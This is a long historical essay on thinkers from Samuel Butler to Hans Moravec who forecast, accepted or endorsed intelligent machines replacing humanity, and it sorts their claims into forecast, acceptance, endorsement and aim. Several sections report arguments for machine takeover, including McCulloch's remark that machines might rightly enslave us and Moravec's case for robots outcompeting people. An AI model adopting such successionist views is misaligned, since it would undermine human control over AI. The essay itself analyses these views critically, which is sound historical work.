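# Machine succession as a goal: AI pioneers who hoped intelligent machines would replace humanity

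## What counts as hoping for machine succession

Machine succession is the prospect that intelligent machines take over from humans as the leading, or only, intelligent beings descended from life on Earth. The idea is older than the computer. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of early thinking about machines that evolve, discusses a letter on the subject that the English author Samuel Butler published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. Some founders of artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the writers who first explained the field to the public, said that thinking machines would be the next species after humans and that this would be good, whereas fiction has often treated the takeover as a catastrophe. People who welcome machine succession today are sometimes called successionists.

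Quotations alone don't reliably show how many of AI's founders hoped machines would replace humanity. A researcher who expects machines to overtake people may be delighted, resigned or frightened, and readers often can't tell which from the one sentence that everyone quotes.

### Replacement, merger and uploading

Replacement is succession in which biological humans die out or live on, perhaps in comfort, with no say over the future. The machines need not attack people. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* places John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932) among the early fictional treatments of the theme. In the story, people and intelligent machines live together peacefully. The human race ends because invaders arrive from another solar system, and the machines design a super-intelligent machine to fight them off.

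In a merger, humans gradually become machines or join with them, and there may never be a point when one species replaces another. People who hope for a merger usually hope to be part of what comes next, which is different from hoping that something better will follow after they are gone.

Uploading means copying the pattern of a human mind into a computer, which its supporters believe would let the person live on there. Whether this counts as replacing humanity depends on whether the copy is the same person as the original. If it is, a world of uploads is a world of people, and nobody has died. But if the copy is only a very good likeness, uploading everyone and discarding the bodies would replace humanity, and volunteers who expected to survive would die. An enthusiast can therefore sincerely describe uploading as a way for everyone to survive, even though someone with another theory of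 personal identity would consider the same plan extinction.

Real statements mix these ideas. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that machine intelligence will gently eliminate humans but remember them kindly, according to the summary in Elon University's collection of predictions. He added that robots are "much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are". Moravec was describing replacement, possibly followed by something like uploading.

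### Four grades of statement

A remark about machine succession can commit its speaker to very different things:

1. Forecast: succession will happen.
2. Acceptance: it would be no loss if it did.
3. Endorsement: it would be good.
4. Aim: people should work to bring it about.

The list is ordered roughly from less to more commitment, but a higher grade does not always include the lower ones. Someone can endorse succession while thinking it will never happen, and many people who warn about AI forecast succession with dread.

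Forecast and acceptance are the hardest pair to tell apart, because people tend to sound calm about what they think is inevitable. Moravec said in the same interview that progress is "inflicted on people", as natural evolution is. Taken alone, that is a forecast. It shows that he did not expect anyone to ask the public's permission, but not whether he minded.

Someone can endorse succession, in the sense of thinking it should happen, without treating it as a reason to act. Even a researcher who endorses it and builds thinking machines for a living may not have it as an aim, because he may do the work out of curiosity or for a salary. A speaker has stated an aim only if he said that others should help bring succession about, or that this was the purpose of his own work.

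None of the grades specifies what happens to the people who are alive at the time. Machines might kill those people, or the people might live out their lives without descendants, stay on as dependants, or upload themselves. Two speakers can welcome succession in the same words while one pictures a massacre and the other a comfortable retirement, so we also need to ask what each speaker thought would happen to the living. Many never said, and their silence is not evidence of either indifference or a humane plan.

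### The people and the record

Here, the early AI community means researchers in AI, robotics and artificial life (the field that builds software or machines that reproduce and evolve), along with writers close to them, from the 1950s to about 2000. It included Marvin Minsky and Danny Hillis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as well as Moravec. The technical papers these researchers published in journals and conference proceedings had little room for their hopes about the human species. They expressed those hopes when journalists asked, or in popular books and fiction. The magazine *Omni* published both interviews and fiction, and The Awl's *The Future According To 1981* quotes an editorial statement that lists interviews with leading thinkers and science fiction among its regular contents. Interviews, popular books and novels are therefore the main record, but they are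 awkward to work from because interviewers choose the questions, editors trim the answers, and a character in a novel may hold opinions that the novelist finds appalling.

### Claude Shannon and the dogs

A quotation from Claude Shannon (1916–2001) seems to be a clear example of hoping for machine succession. He visualises a time "when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans", and adds, "I'm rooting for the machines." Shannon created information theory, the mathematics of sending messages through noisy channels, while at Bell Laboratories. He also wrote a founding paper on computer chess, built a mechanical mouse that learned its way through a maze, and, according to Sulat's *Claude before Claude*, co-organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name.

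The sentence is widely quoted, with varying attributions. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* presents it as a warning about superintelligent AI, which is odd because it declares support for the robots. Notable Quotes' *Quotations about artificial intelligence* wrongly credits it to *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon's technical work on signals and noise. It comes from *Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987), an interview with Shannon and his wife Betty at their home near MIT. *Omni* published the interview in August 1987, and a slightly different version accompanies Shannon's collected papers.

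In that version, the two halves of the quotation address different questions and appear in the opposite order. Liversidge, who had been admiring the computerised chess machines in Shannon's toy room, asked whether he found it depressing that chess computers were getting so strong. "I am not depressed by it. I am rooting for machines," Shannon replied, and said that he had always been on their side. Betty Shannon added that some people got very angry when he said that. Shannon then raised, unprompted, the question of whether machines would replace people, and said, "I don't know. That's a hard question."

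Liversidge then asked Shannon about the difference between life and non-life, whether robots would ever be complex enough to be friends of people, and whether he could imagine such a friendship himself. Shannon said he could, very easily. He saw no limit to what machines could do, and he could visualise that "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans".

Wikiquote's *Claude Elwood Shannon* has what appears to be the magazine's own wording, and the remarks are separate there too. In this version, "rooting for the machines!" is followed by "Ha-ha!", which shows that Shannon was enjoying himself. In the collected papers, he says that "it may be possible" for machines to do almost everything better than people within a century or so, but in the Wikiquote text he says they will. Someone's editing turned the possibility into a forecast, and Shannon was still alive to object when the interview was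 printed.

The joined version was circulating by 1 March 2001, five days after Shannon's death, when Jim Fehlinger (2001) forwarded a friend's message containing it to a mailing list, in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*. That message cites *Omni* and gives the remarks about dogs and rooting as two adjacent sentences, which later copies merge into one. A pull quote in the magazine could have paired them first, and neither transcript would show it. The pairing turned a remark about rooting for a chess computer into one about rooting for the robots that will keep us as pets.

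In comparing future humans to dogs, Shannon predicted only that machines would become superior. In both versions of the interview, he declined to commit himself on replacement itself. His remark about rooting for the machines is harder to classify. It probably wasn't only about chess, since Shannon went straight on from chess to replacement, and Betty's aside suggests that he regularly provoked guests with the idea and that they took it to heart. It is fair to read the interview as accepting replacement, but reading it as an endorsement depends on the misquotation. The dog comparison doesn't suggest harm to living people, since it came up in a conversation about friendship and dogs do quite well out of humans. But dogs have no say in how things are run, so a world in which humans held their position would count as replacement even if nobody came to harm.

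### The rest of what Shannon said

A less famous quotation from Shannon is stronger. In *The Man-Machines*, a chapter of their 2017 biography *A Mind at Play*, Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman report that in 1984 Shannon set AI four goals for 2001. One program should become world chess champion, another should have a poem accepted by the *New Yorker*, another should prove the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem about prime numbers), and the "most important" should pick stocks that beat the prime rate by 50 percent. He wrote that these goals could begin "a phase-out of the stupid, entropy-increasing, and militant human race" in favor of the computer, which he described as a more logical and friendly species.

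Taken literally, Shannon's statement endorses replacement, since he says who goes, who stays, and why the exchange is an improvement. The biographers call it half-joking, as does the photo caption from their book reproduced in Futility Closet's *Things to Come* (2024). That is their judgement of his tone, though his list supports it by ranking stock-picking above the Riemann hypothesis. The chapter does not say where the line first appeared, which makes it harder to judge how serious he was, because an after-dinner speech would call for a different reading than a report to a funding agency.

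Shannon's other remarks are mixed. In a *Vogue* profile that Soni and Goodman recovered, he said that thinking machines would in the long run be "a boon to humanity" and that the point was to make them so as rapidly as possible. He was stating an aim there, but the aim was to benefit humans. He later predicted to an interviewer that people would invent machines smarter and longer-lasting than themselves, "and so we're no longer useful". In the same answer, he complained that surgeons can only cut parts out of a human body and never put better ones in. This was a forecast, and he sounded largely accepting of it.

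John Horgan interviewed Shannon on 2 November 1989 and published parts of the interview in *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*. Shannon thought it plausible that machines would be "beyond humans" within a few decades. Asked whether he worried that they would take over some human functions, he said he was not really worried about a full takeover: "so long as we build them, they won't take over." He said this two years after *Omni*, and it comes close to denying the forecast that the famous quotation depends on. Shannon also told Horgan that Bell Labs had never pressed him to do something more practical, and that he had always cared more about whether a problem was exciting than about what the solution would do. If that account is honest, it is hard to attribute any aim to him, let alone the aim of replacing the human race.

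Shannon therefore belongs among those who predicted that machines would surpass humans. He sometimes seemed to accept that prospect, and he endorsed it once, though he may not have meant it. Selective quotation could make him look like either a successionist or a humanist.

### *Machina sapiens*

The mock-Latin name *Machina sapiens*, modeled on *Homo sapiens*, expresses the idea of a successor species. There is little evidence that any of the pioneers coined it.

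Machines had Latin names in print by the early 1950s. *A Machine that Learns*, published in Scientific American in August 1951, was about *Machina docilis*, "descendant of Machina speculatrix", a small imitation of life that the magazine had described in May 1950. The British neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter created both. His names borrow the form of a biological classification and even allow for descent, but they label particular devices and contain no claim that machines will replace humans.

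The phrase *Machina sapiens* appears in an article by Tamiko Thiel for the Ylem Newsletter, the publication of a group of artists who work with science and technology. Thiel was the visual designer of the Connection Machine, a computer with tens of thousands of simple processors that Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, built in the 1980s. She recalls that it was meant to be "the first of a new genus: Machina Sapiens, the thinking machine". Thiel wrote this account of the early 1980s after the Cold War had ended, and its most recent source dates from 1992. It is unclear from the article whether anyone at the company used the phrase at the time or Thiel chose it later to describe what they had been trying to do.

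Thiel was an insider at an AI company, but her job was to make the machine look like what it was. Her phrase describes an ambition for the machine, not the future of humans. No printed use of the term by Shannon, Minsky, Hillis or Moravec has been found. This is only weak evidence that they didn't use it, since anyone with a little school Latin could have made the joke independently, and more than one person probably did. Neither the term's origin nor any claim that the pioneers used it to name their successors has been established.

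## The idea before it had a movement, 1863 to 1981

On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter about what sort of creature would come after humans "in the supremacy of the earth". Samuel Butler, who occasionally wrote for the paper, had written it under the name Cellarius. He was a recent Cambridge graduate who had decided not to follow his father into the clergy, and he was running a sheep station in New Zealand when he got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

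Comparisons between machines and species were already in print. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, the first may be an 1860 review by Darwin's American friend Asa Gray. To explain natural selection, Gray asked readers to imagine boats that could have offspring. Builders would keep the best boats for each purpose, and the in-between designs would die out. Butler later used natural selection to predict the future of machines.

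### Butler's argument

Butler began by treating machines as a new kingdom of life. Plants had developed from minerals and animals had followed plants, so machines might be next, with Victorian engines as the crude ancestors of later machines. Machines also had lines of descent. The watch came from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and some machines still had useless parts that showed what they had developed from. Usefulness to people played the role that natural selection plays among animals.

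Butler then compared how fast machines and living things had developed. Machinery had gone from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, while animals and plants had hardly changed. People were also giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that humans would in time become the inferior race.

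But if people select machines for usefulness, machines should get better at serving people, and it isn't obvious why they would ever stop. Butler saw this problem. He wrote that machines that can't reproduce depend on humans to survive as a kind, so they would look after us about as well as we look after horses and dogs, and we would probably be better off than in our "present wild state". But he thought people would eventually supply the missing reproductive organs, because it was in their interest to build machines that build machines, and factories were already doing it. Meanwhile, more people every day spent their lives tending machinery. This is a better argument than the one about speed. On this account, control could pass to machines without any machine wanting it, since each step would suit the people who took it.

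The letter also has a passage that would look like an endorsement if printed alone. Butler called the future machines "glorious creatures" that would be free of jealousy, avarice and guilt, and would be all that the best and wisest human could aspire to be. Freedom from guilt is a weak reason to prefer them, since a watch feels no guilt either. But a page or two later he demanded "war to the death" against every machine. If readers objected that nobody could now do without machinery, he answered, this only proved that their servitude had begun.

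Cellarius predicted that machines would succeed humanity and that people would be comfortable under them. He admired these successors but wanted them destroyed, so selective quotation could make him appear to support or oppose succession.

### Whether Butler was joking

Butler developed the idea most fully in three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. Some reviewers thought he was making fun of Darwin. In a letter (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Darwin Correspondence Project), he assured Darwin that he was not. He called machine succession an "obviously absurd theory" and said he had first worked it out "for mere fun" and "without a particle of serious meaning".

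Samuel Butler told Darwin that his target in the novel was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the bishop Joseph Butler had defended Christianity by analogy with nature. His reasoning was that if a clever writer could use analogy to show that steam engines would inherit the earth, he could use it to show anything. He gave readers the same explanation in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, where he wrote of a "specious misuse of analogy" but declined to name the book he had in mind.

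He had reasons to play the idea down. He admired Darwin and didn't want to offend him. He also admitted in the same letter that he had hidden his purpose, partly because people think harder about a puzzle. And he had worked on the joke for nine years. In an 1865 letter to *The Press*, he described machines as extra limbs that natural selection preserves along with their users, an idea closer to merger than to replacement. He published another essay on machine evolution in London that year.

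In *Erewhon*, Butler answered the objection that no machine makes a complete copy of itself. Flowers need bees to reproduce, and ant colonies leave reproduction to specialists, so a group of machines that make other machines could count as a reproductive system. *Babbage Meets Darwin* records his fear that machines would make life so easy that the human body would become "purely rudimentary". In *Unconscious Memory* (1880), he recalled wondering whether living things might be only very intricate mechanisms, in which case a complicated enough machine would be alive.

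Commentators still disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or attack it. He was probably serious about the question of what life is, and much less serious about the forecast. Butler himself called the forecast absurd, and even Cellarius wanted to stop machine succession, so Butler can't count as someone who hoped for it.

### Warnings from fiction

George Eliot raised a different worry in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), a book of essays whose invented narrator imagines machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put unskilled workers out of a job first and the cleverest people last, and humans die out. The machines carry on everything that people used to do, including "mute orations, mute rhapsodies", with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". If Eliot's narrator is right about them, Butler's contented machines wouldn't be content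 and nobody would be better off for their existence, which is an objection that anyone who endorses replacement has to answer.

Butler suspected Eliot of taking the idea from *Erewhon*, though she knew enough of the science of the day to have reached it on her own. Fifty years later, the theme was still a warning in S. Fowler Wright's 1929 story "Automata", in which machines design their own offspring and humanity goes extinct. In the story, the takeover is the inevitable next stage of evolution. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* notes that only a war disastrous enough to wreck the world's machinery could have prevented it.

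### J. D. Bernal's new species

J. D. Bernal, a young Cambridge scientist who became famous for his work on crystals, published a more cheerful version the same year, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He observed that people had been changing their surroundings for thousands of years but had only just begun to understand their own bodies, which he expected them to start changing too. After an ordinary life in the flesh, a person would have surgeons move their brain into a machine with mechanical senses and limbs. Bernal thought such people would be much better suited to space than those whose whole bodies still needed oxygen. Later, brains would join into compound minds.

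*The Man of the Future*, a newspaper summary from the time, called Bernal's book "briskly dogmatic and provocative" and said its future humans would give up the earth, their bodies, most of their desires, and finally their separate individuality. According to *Red Scientist*, a Verso essay on his life, Bernal wrote the book before and while becoming a Marxist, and he envisioned people evolving into disembodied intelligences.

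Bernal described the outcome as "virtually a new species or several new species" and gave it "about an even chance of occurring". Few writers on this subject have put a number on their forecast. The new beings start out as people, so his scheme is a merger for anyone who joins but a replacement for those who stay behind. He thought those left behind might keep the earth, perhaps as a human zoo whose keepers ran it so well that the inhabitants never noticed. Bernal accepted this future and seems to have rather liked it, although he presented it as something to analyse rather than a programme to join.

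### Alan Turing expects machines to take control

Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, was fond of *Erewhon* as a teenager, and his mother thought it might have prompted him to think about building an intelligent machine. He cited the novel in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a talk to the '51 Society in Manchester. He assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and said that they would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and would before long "outstrip our feeble powers". He concluded that people would eventually have to "expect the machines to take control", as Butler had described.

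Butler had called the theory obviously absurd, but Turing used it as a conditional forecast. Scholars disagree about how seriously he meant it. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers in *The Essential Turing* (2004), dismissed such passages as "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, writing in 2015, read them as gentle but partly serious mockery, and thought Turing seemed almost to welcome the humiliation he predicted.

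Proudfoot had in mind Turing's other talk of that year, *Can digital computers think?* (1951), which the BBC broadcast on 15 May. Turing said there that even if people kept machines in their place, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared the danger to being overtaken by the pig or the rat. He thought it would probably come within a thousand years, if it came at all, and called it "something which can give us anxiety".

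Turing enjoyed puncturing human pride, especially that of intellectuals. He had written in 1948 that intellectual people were as unwilling as anyone to admit that humans could have rivals, and that they had more to lose. In the Manchester talk he told them not to worry about unemployment, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. In 1950 he wrote that he hoped machines would compete with people in every purely intellectual field. But nothing in these talks suggests that he wanted humans gone, and if he had hoped for machine rule, he would hardly have told his listeners that it could give them anxiety.

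### Warren McCulloch and the fun of machines

Warren McCulloch came much closer to endorsing the idea. In 1943 he and Walter Pitts published the first mathematical model of nerve cells as logical switches, an ancestor of today's neural networks. *The Living Machine*, a documentary from the early 1960s, shows him at MIT recalling that his family had expected him to enter the Episcopal ministry. He says he was drawn to mathematics instead because "there was more fun in it".

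McCulloch also used fun as the standard in the remark people quote on succession. He said that he had never much liked people, that man was about the nastiest and most destructive of the animals, and that if machines could have more fun than we do, he saw no reason why they shouldn't take over, or even enslave us. This goes beyond accepting a takeover, because he gave a reason to prefer the machines. He also said what might happen to living people, which most speakers avoided. If machines could have fun, his standard would also meet Eliot's objection.

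It was a spoken remark from a man who enjoyed shocking people, much like Claude Shannon's line about phasing out the human race. He didn't ask anyone to bring about the takeover.

### I. J. Good's condition

Butler's machines needed people to design and build their offspring. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a machine that could design its own successor. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the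 last invention that people need ever make.

Good wrote that the last claim holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good wanted people to build the machine soon because he believed that human survival depended on it, and he forecast that machines would become far more intelligent than people. But his condition was that the machine be docile, and he wanted humans to survive and stay in charge, which is the opposite of machine succession. The weak point in his argument is docility. He gives no reason to expect it, and a machine that will honestly explain how to control it is already under control in the most important respect.

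### Arthur C. Clarke's retirement plan

Three years later, Arthur C. Clarke published *The Mind of the Machine* in the December 1968 issue of *Playboy*. *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film he co-wrote about a computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew, came out the same year. Clarke quoted Good as saying that the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need make", but left out Good's condition about keeping the machine under control. Shortened this way, the sentence was about never having to work again. "Need is the operative word here," Clarke wrote, and went on to discuss leisure.

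Clarke did see the danger. Good had also written that building such a machine would be playing with fire, and that fire had once helped humans keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied that this time we might be the other animals. He also quoted Marvin Minsky, the MIT researcher, on whether people could keep some control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to", and called those words ominous.

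But the future Clarke went on to describe is pleasant. Humans are no longer the dominant species. They are rare and mostly nomadic, in a world that has largely gone back to wilderness, and they spend their time on games, art and learning. The machines live in the deep sea or in orbit and share what they know with anyone who can follow it. Eventually the machines may leave for the stars and hand the solar system back to people who no longer want to run it.

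Clarke asked how many people an automated world should contain and noted that one possible answer was zero. He suggested about a million, at a time when more than three billion were alive. Birth control could bring the number down, but he added that the machines might order euthanasia for anyone with an IQ under 150, and hoped that "such drastic measures will not be necessary". He was joking, at least about the IQ test. Even so, the machines in the joke have the power of life and death, and Clarke never explains why they would use it kindly. He offered the Amish of Pennsylvania as a model for the two societies because they prosper inside a larger society that they have mostly rejected, but they prosper because their neighbours let them.

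Clarke ended by suggesting that our role is "not to worship God—but to create him", after which "our work will be done" and it will be time to play. He forecast succession with confidence and accepted it. The ending comes close to endorsing it, since it makes building our superiors the purpose of human life, although he wrote only that this "may be" our role.

### Minsky and the pets

In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could plan its own movements. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. He also quoted Minsky as saying that once computers had control, we might never get it back, and that if we were lucky they might decide to keep us as pets.

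Minsky objected that Darrach had misquoted him. Histories of AI usually mention his complaint in connection with the three-to-eight-year forecast, which became notorious when it failed, so it is harder to tell whether he also denied saying that we would be lucky to end up as pets. Even if he said exactly that, the remark is a poor guide to his hopes, because it would have been a warning or a grim joke.

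The words that worried Clarke are more informative, because they raise the possibility that people might not want to keep control. Minsky didn't say there whether he would want to keep it, and he argued for intelligent successors only much later, in an essay.

### Robert Jastrow's way out

Robert Jastrow, an American physicist who had founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, gave a popular audience an even more optimistic account of machine succession in *The Enchanted Loom* (1981). The book presents the history of life as the improvement of brains, from the first vertebrates to humans and then to computers. He thought human evolution was nearly over and that a new kind of intelligent life, based on silicon, would take its place.

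Evolution doesn't work towards intelligence, and most living things have done well without much of it. Replacement looks like progress in this account because each earlier stage ends with a cleverer animal, so readers expect another. But coming later doesn't make a species better, and even if the next one were cleverer, the humans it displaced would still need some reason to be pleased.

Jastrow imagined a bold scientist who transfers the contents of his mind into a computer and lives on inside it, free from the weaknesses of the flesh. He offered readers the chance to become one of the successors and never die, rather than the comfortable retirement Clarke had promised. His book is therefore an endorsement, but largely of uploading.

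## Hans Moravec's case for robots as humanity's children, 1978 to 1999

In 1978, three years before Robert Jastrow's book, Hans Moravec described how a surgeon could move a mind into a computer about a hundred neurons at a time. He saw uploading as an option for people who couldn't bear to be left behind. He expected robots to inherit the universe whether or not people uploaded themselves, and he thought we should be pleased, as parents are when their children outdo them. No other working roboticist of the time made as full a case for machine succession.

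Moravec was born in 1948. According to the short biography in Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he built robots as a child and won a Montreal science fair with one, a light-seeking turtle similar to W. Grey Walter's machines. He helped design planetary rovers for NASA as a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, and later moved to Carnegie Mellon.

Moravec first made his case in the essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He revised it in 1978, and the science-fiction magazine *Analog* printed it in 1979. He repeated much of the argument in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) and then wrote two books for general readers, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). His views are easier to establish than Claude Shannon's or Warren McCulloch's because he wrote about them at length and repeated them for more than twenty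 years.

### How much computing a brain is worth

Moravec needed to show that machines would match people soon enough to matter. He thought progress in AI depended mainly on computing power, so he tried to work out how much a brain has. He took a part of the nervous system that does a job computers can also do, estimated the computing power that job requires, and scaled up to the whole brain.

He chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and robot-vision programs do something similar. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec reasoned as follows:

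1. A program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement.
2. A million detections therefore take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

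The multiplication is correct, but the scaling from retina to brain is shaky. In *Mind Children* (1988) he had put the brain at about 10^13 calculations a second, and he still used that figure in *The Age of Robots* (1993). His figure for the retina was the same billion, so the whole difference comes from the scaling. By his own 1998 counts, the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give only 10^12. Scaling by volume gives a hundred times that, and his 1988 figure falls between the two.

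He also gave the retina's area as less than a square centimetre, but a whole adult retina covers about ten. Using the larger area would cut the 1998 estimate by a factor of ten or more. In a later version of the estimate, which the Foresight Institute quotes, he counted only the retina's "processing circuitry", at 0.02 grams. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much, which gives 75 million MIPS before rounding.

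Moravec checked his result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, and ordinary chess programs use about 16,000 instructions per position, so he rated it at about 3 million MIPS for chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the close match as support. But nobody had measured that share. Moravec's 1988 estimate would have put it at about a third, which he could also have called plausible.

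The estimate is for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons. Moravec acknowledged that copying every neuron in detail would take more computing power.

Home computers have now reached both of his figures for speed. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, can do about 10^14 arithmetic operations a second. In 1998 Moravec forecast that home computers would have that much power before 2030. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which is roughly the card's price in 1998 dollars. The comparison is loose, because a graphics card reaches its top speed only when it does the same thing to many numbers at once. The card also holds only about 1/3,000 of the 100 million megabytes that Moravec estimated for the brain's memory.

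Even so, this forecast was good, and much better than his first. In the 1970s he had thought the hardware for human equivalence might be available in ten years, and might cost no more than a pocket calculator fifteen years after that.

Many of Moravec's colleagues thought intelligent machines were centuries away, because fifty years of work had produced machines that barely matched an insect. He replied that the field had "marked time" for thirty of those years. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers ran their programs on computers of about 1 MIPS, because as prices fell, the field bought more machines instead of faster ones.

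### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected robots to repeat the history of animal minds, only much faster. He argued that animals have spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people are not very good at it. This explained why computers could already play chess at grandmaster level while robots still struggled to find and pick up the pieces. He therefore thought the hardest part of intelligence would come from building robots that had to cope with the physical world.

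Moravec set out this timetable in 1993:

| Decade | Computing power (MIPS) | Comparable animals | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptiles | Getting around and handling objects |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammals | Learning from success and failure |
| 2020–2030 | 1 million | Primates | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
| 2030–2040 | 3 million | Humans | Reasoning about the simulation |

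The last figure was lower than his estimate for the brain in the same essay, and he raised it to 30 million in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994).

His example was a robot in a cramped kitchen. A first-generation robot would get stuck until its owner moved something or found new software. A second-generation robot would make several false starts and then find its own way to do the job. A third-generation robot would practise in its head beforehand and probably succeed on the first try. If someone told a fourth-generation robot that the bath was running, it would work out that the bath would overflow, and it would go to turn off the tap.

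The first generation of robots Moravec predicted didn't arrive on time. Nobody was mass-producing a general-purpose household robot by 2010, although 1,000 MIPS had been cheap for years, so computing power can't have been the only obstacle. The systems that came to hold conversations and write software learned largely from text, without bodies. None of this refutes his argument for succession, which only requires machines that can do people's work more cheaply than people can.

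### Economic competition

In his first essay, Moravec argued that machines only as clever as people would outcompete them, because the machines would cost less to make and maintain and would work without getting tired. They could also take jobs as engineers and improve their own designs, so they would soon become cleverer than people. However benevolent the machines were, he wrote, "homo sapiens will simply be outclassed."

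Space was his favourite example. Keeping a human alive there takes heavy machinery, while a robot could be built "to live in free space and love it". He noted that landing people on the Moon had cost forty billion dollars and landing machines on Mars only one billion. Communities in space with more machines per person would therefore grow faster, he argued, and their human members would become a "parasitic drag". Machines would multiply faster than people, so the ratio of people to machines would approach zero without anyone having to die early. In 1978 Moravec wrote that humans "will not necessarily become fewer".

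He then asked why any sane person wouldn't try to delay all this, and gave two answers. The first was that if the United States alone halted technological development, the Soviet Union would defeat it militarily or its trading partners would outcompete it industrially, and the ideals behind the decision would stop mattering. The second was that if the whole human race agreed to stop, it would almost certainly go extinct, because sooner or later it would face a deadly virus, an asteroid or an alien invasion that it was too weak to deal with.

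In a passage of *Robot* that the computer scientist Bill Joy later made famous, Moravec claimed that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. When a land bridge joined the Americas, he wrote, northern mammals wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market, robots would likewise wipe out humans by bidding up the price of land and energy until people couldn't afford to live.

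The example is weaker than Moravec made it sound. Opossums, armadillos and porcupines went north and are still there, and the southern extinctions took far longer than a few thousand years. Kevin Kelly, who liked Moravec's idea of robots as our children, objected on his blog The Technium that most extinctions have other causes, such as climate change and comets, and that inventing a new niche is easier than taking an occupied one. Moravec's own essays partly support Kelly, since he thought robots would do best in space, where hardly anybody lives. But robots that grew without limit would eventually compete with people for matter and energy, so starting in space would only postpone the conflict.

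Even if Moravec was right that machines will outcompete humans, that wouldn't make the outcome good. Competition favours whatever spreads fastest, and many things that spread fast are bad, including the deadly virus on his own list. Someone who hates the idea of succession could accept every step of his argument and conclude only that humanity is in trouble.

Moravec's warning about extinction supports replacing humans with robots only if the robots would count as us in some way. Replacement wouldn't protect humans from asteroids, though it could satisfy most people's wish that something of us survive. The moral case therefore depends on whether the robots really would be our children.

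### A comfortable retirement

In the 1970s Moravec offered little to people who wanted to go on living as they were. By 1993 he had a plan for them, which he called "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race."

Moravec's plan began with the problem that if robots did all the work, money would accumulate in the companies that owned them and nobody else would have any to spend. In what he called the "ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with goods that people needed but couldn't buy. He thought voters would solve this by taxing the robot companies and paying out the money through social security, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. He also described a proposal by James Albus, an automation expert at the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned the automated industries.

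Moravec wasn't worried that people would hate having nothing to do. He said that hunter-gatherers in a good climate could find several days' food in an afternoon, and that most citizens of Kuwait and other oil states seemed happy enough while foreign workers did the labour.

The robots would keep paying because people would build the law into them. Each company's software would contain something like all of corporate law, so that it had no wish to cheat, and the law-abiding companies would act together against any that broke the law. Robots wouldn't get the vote, and Moravec had few qualms about keeping them in "disenfranchised bondage" because, unlike a human slave, a robot "can be constructed to enjoy the role."

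Under this arrangement, people aren't replaced as long as their votes affect what happens. But Moravec also expected the companies to study their customers' minds closely enough to steer them with small cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers." People that easy to steer would have little real say, even if they kept voting.

The plan is also hard to reconcile with his argument that societies that carry human passengers lose out in competition with those that don't. Moravec's solution was to keep the competition away from Earth. People who wanted to become much more than human would have to give up their income, their vote and their right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up in space. He called these emigrants Exes, and used the same name for robot companies that had lost their owners on Earth. The Exes would redesign themselves however they liked, and the laws built into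 the companies would gradually stop mattering.

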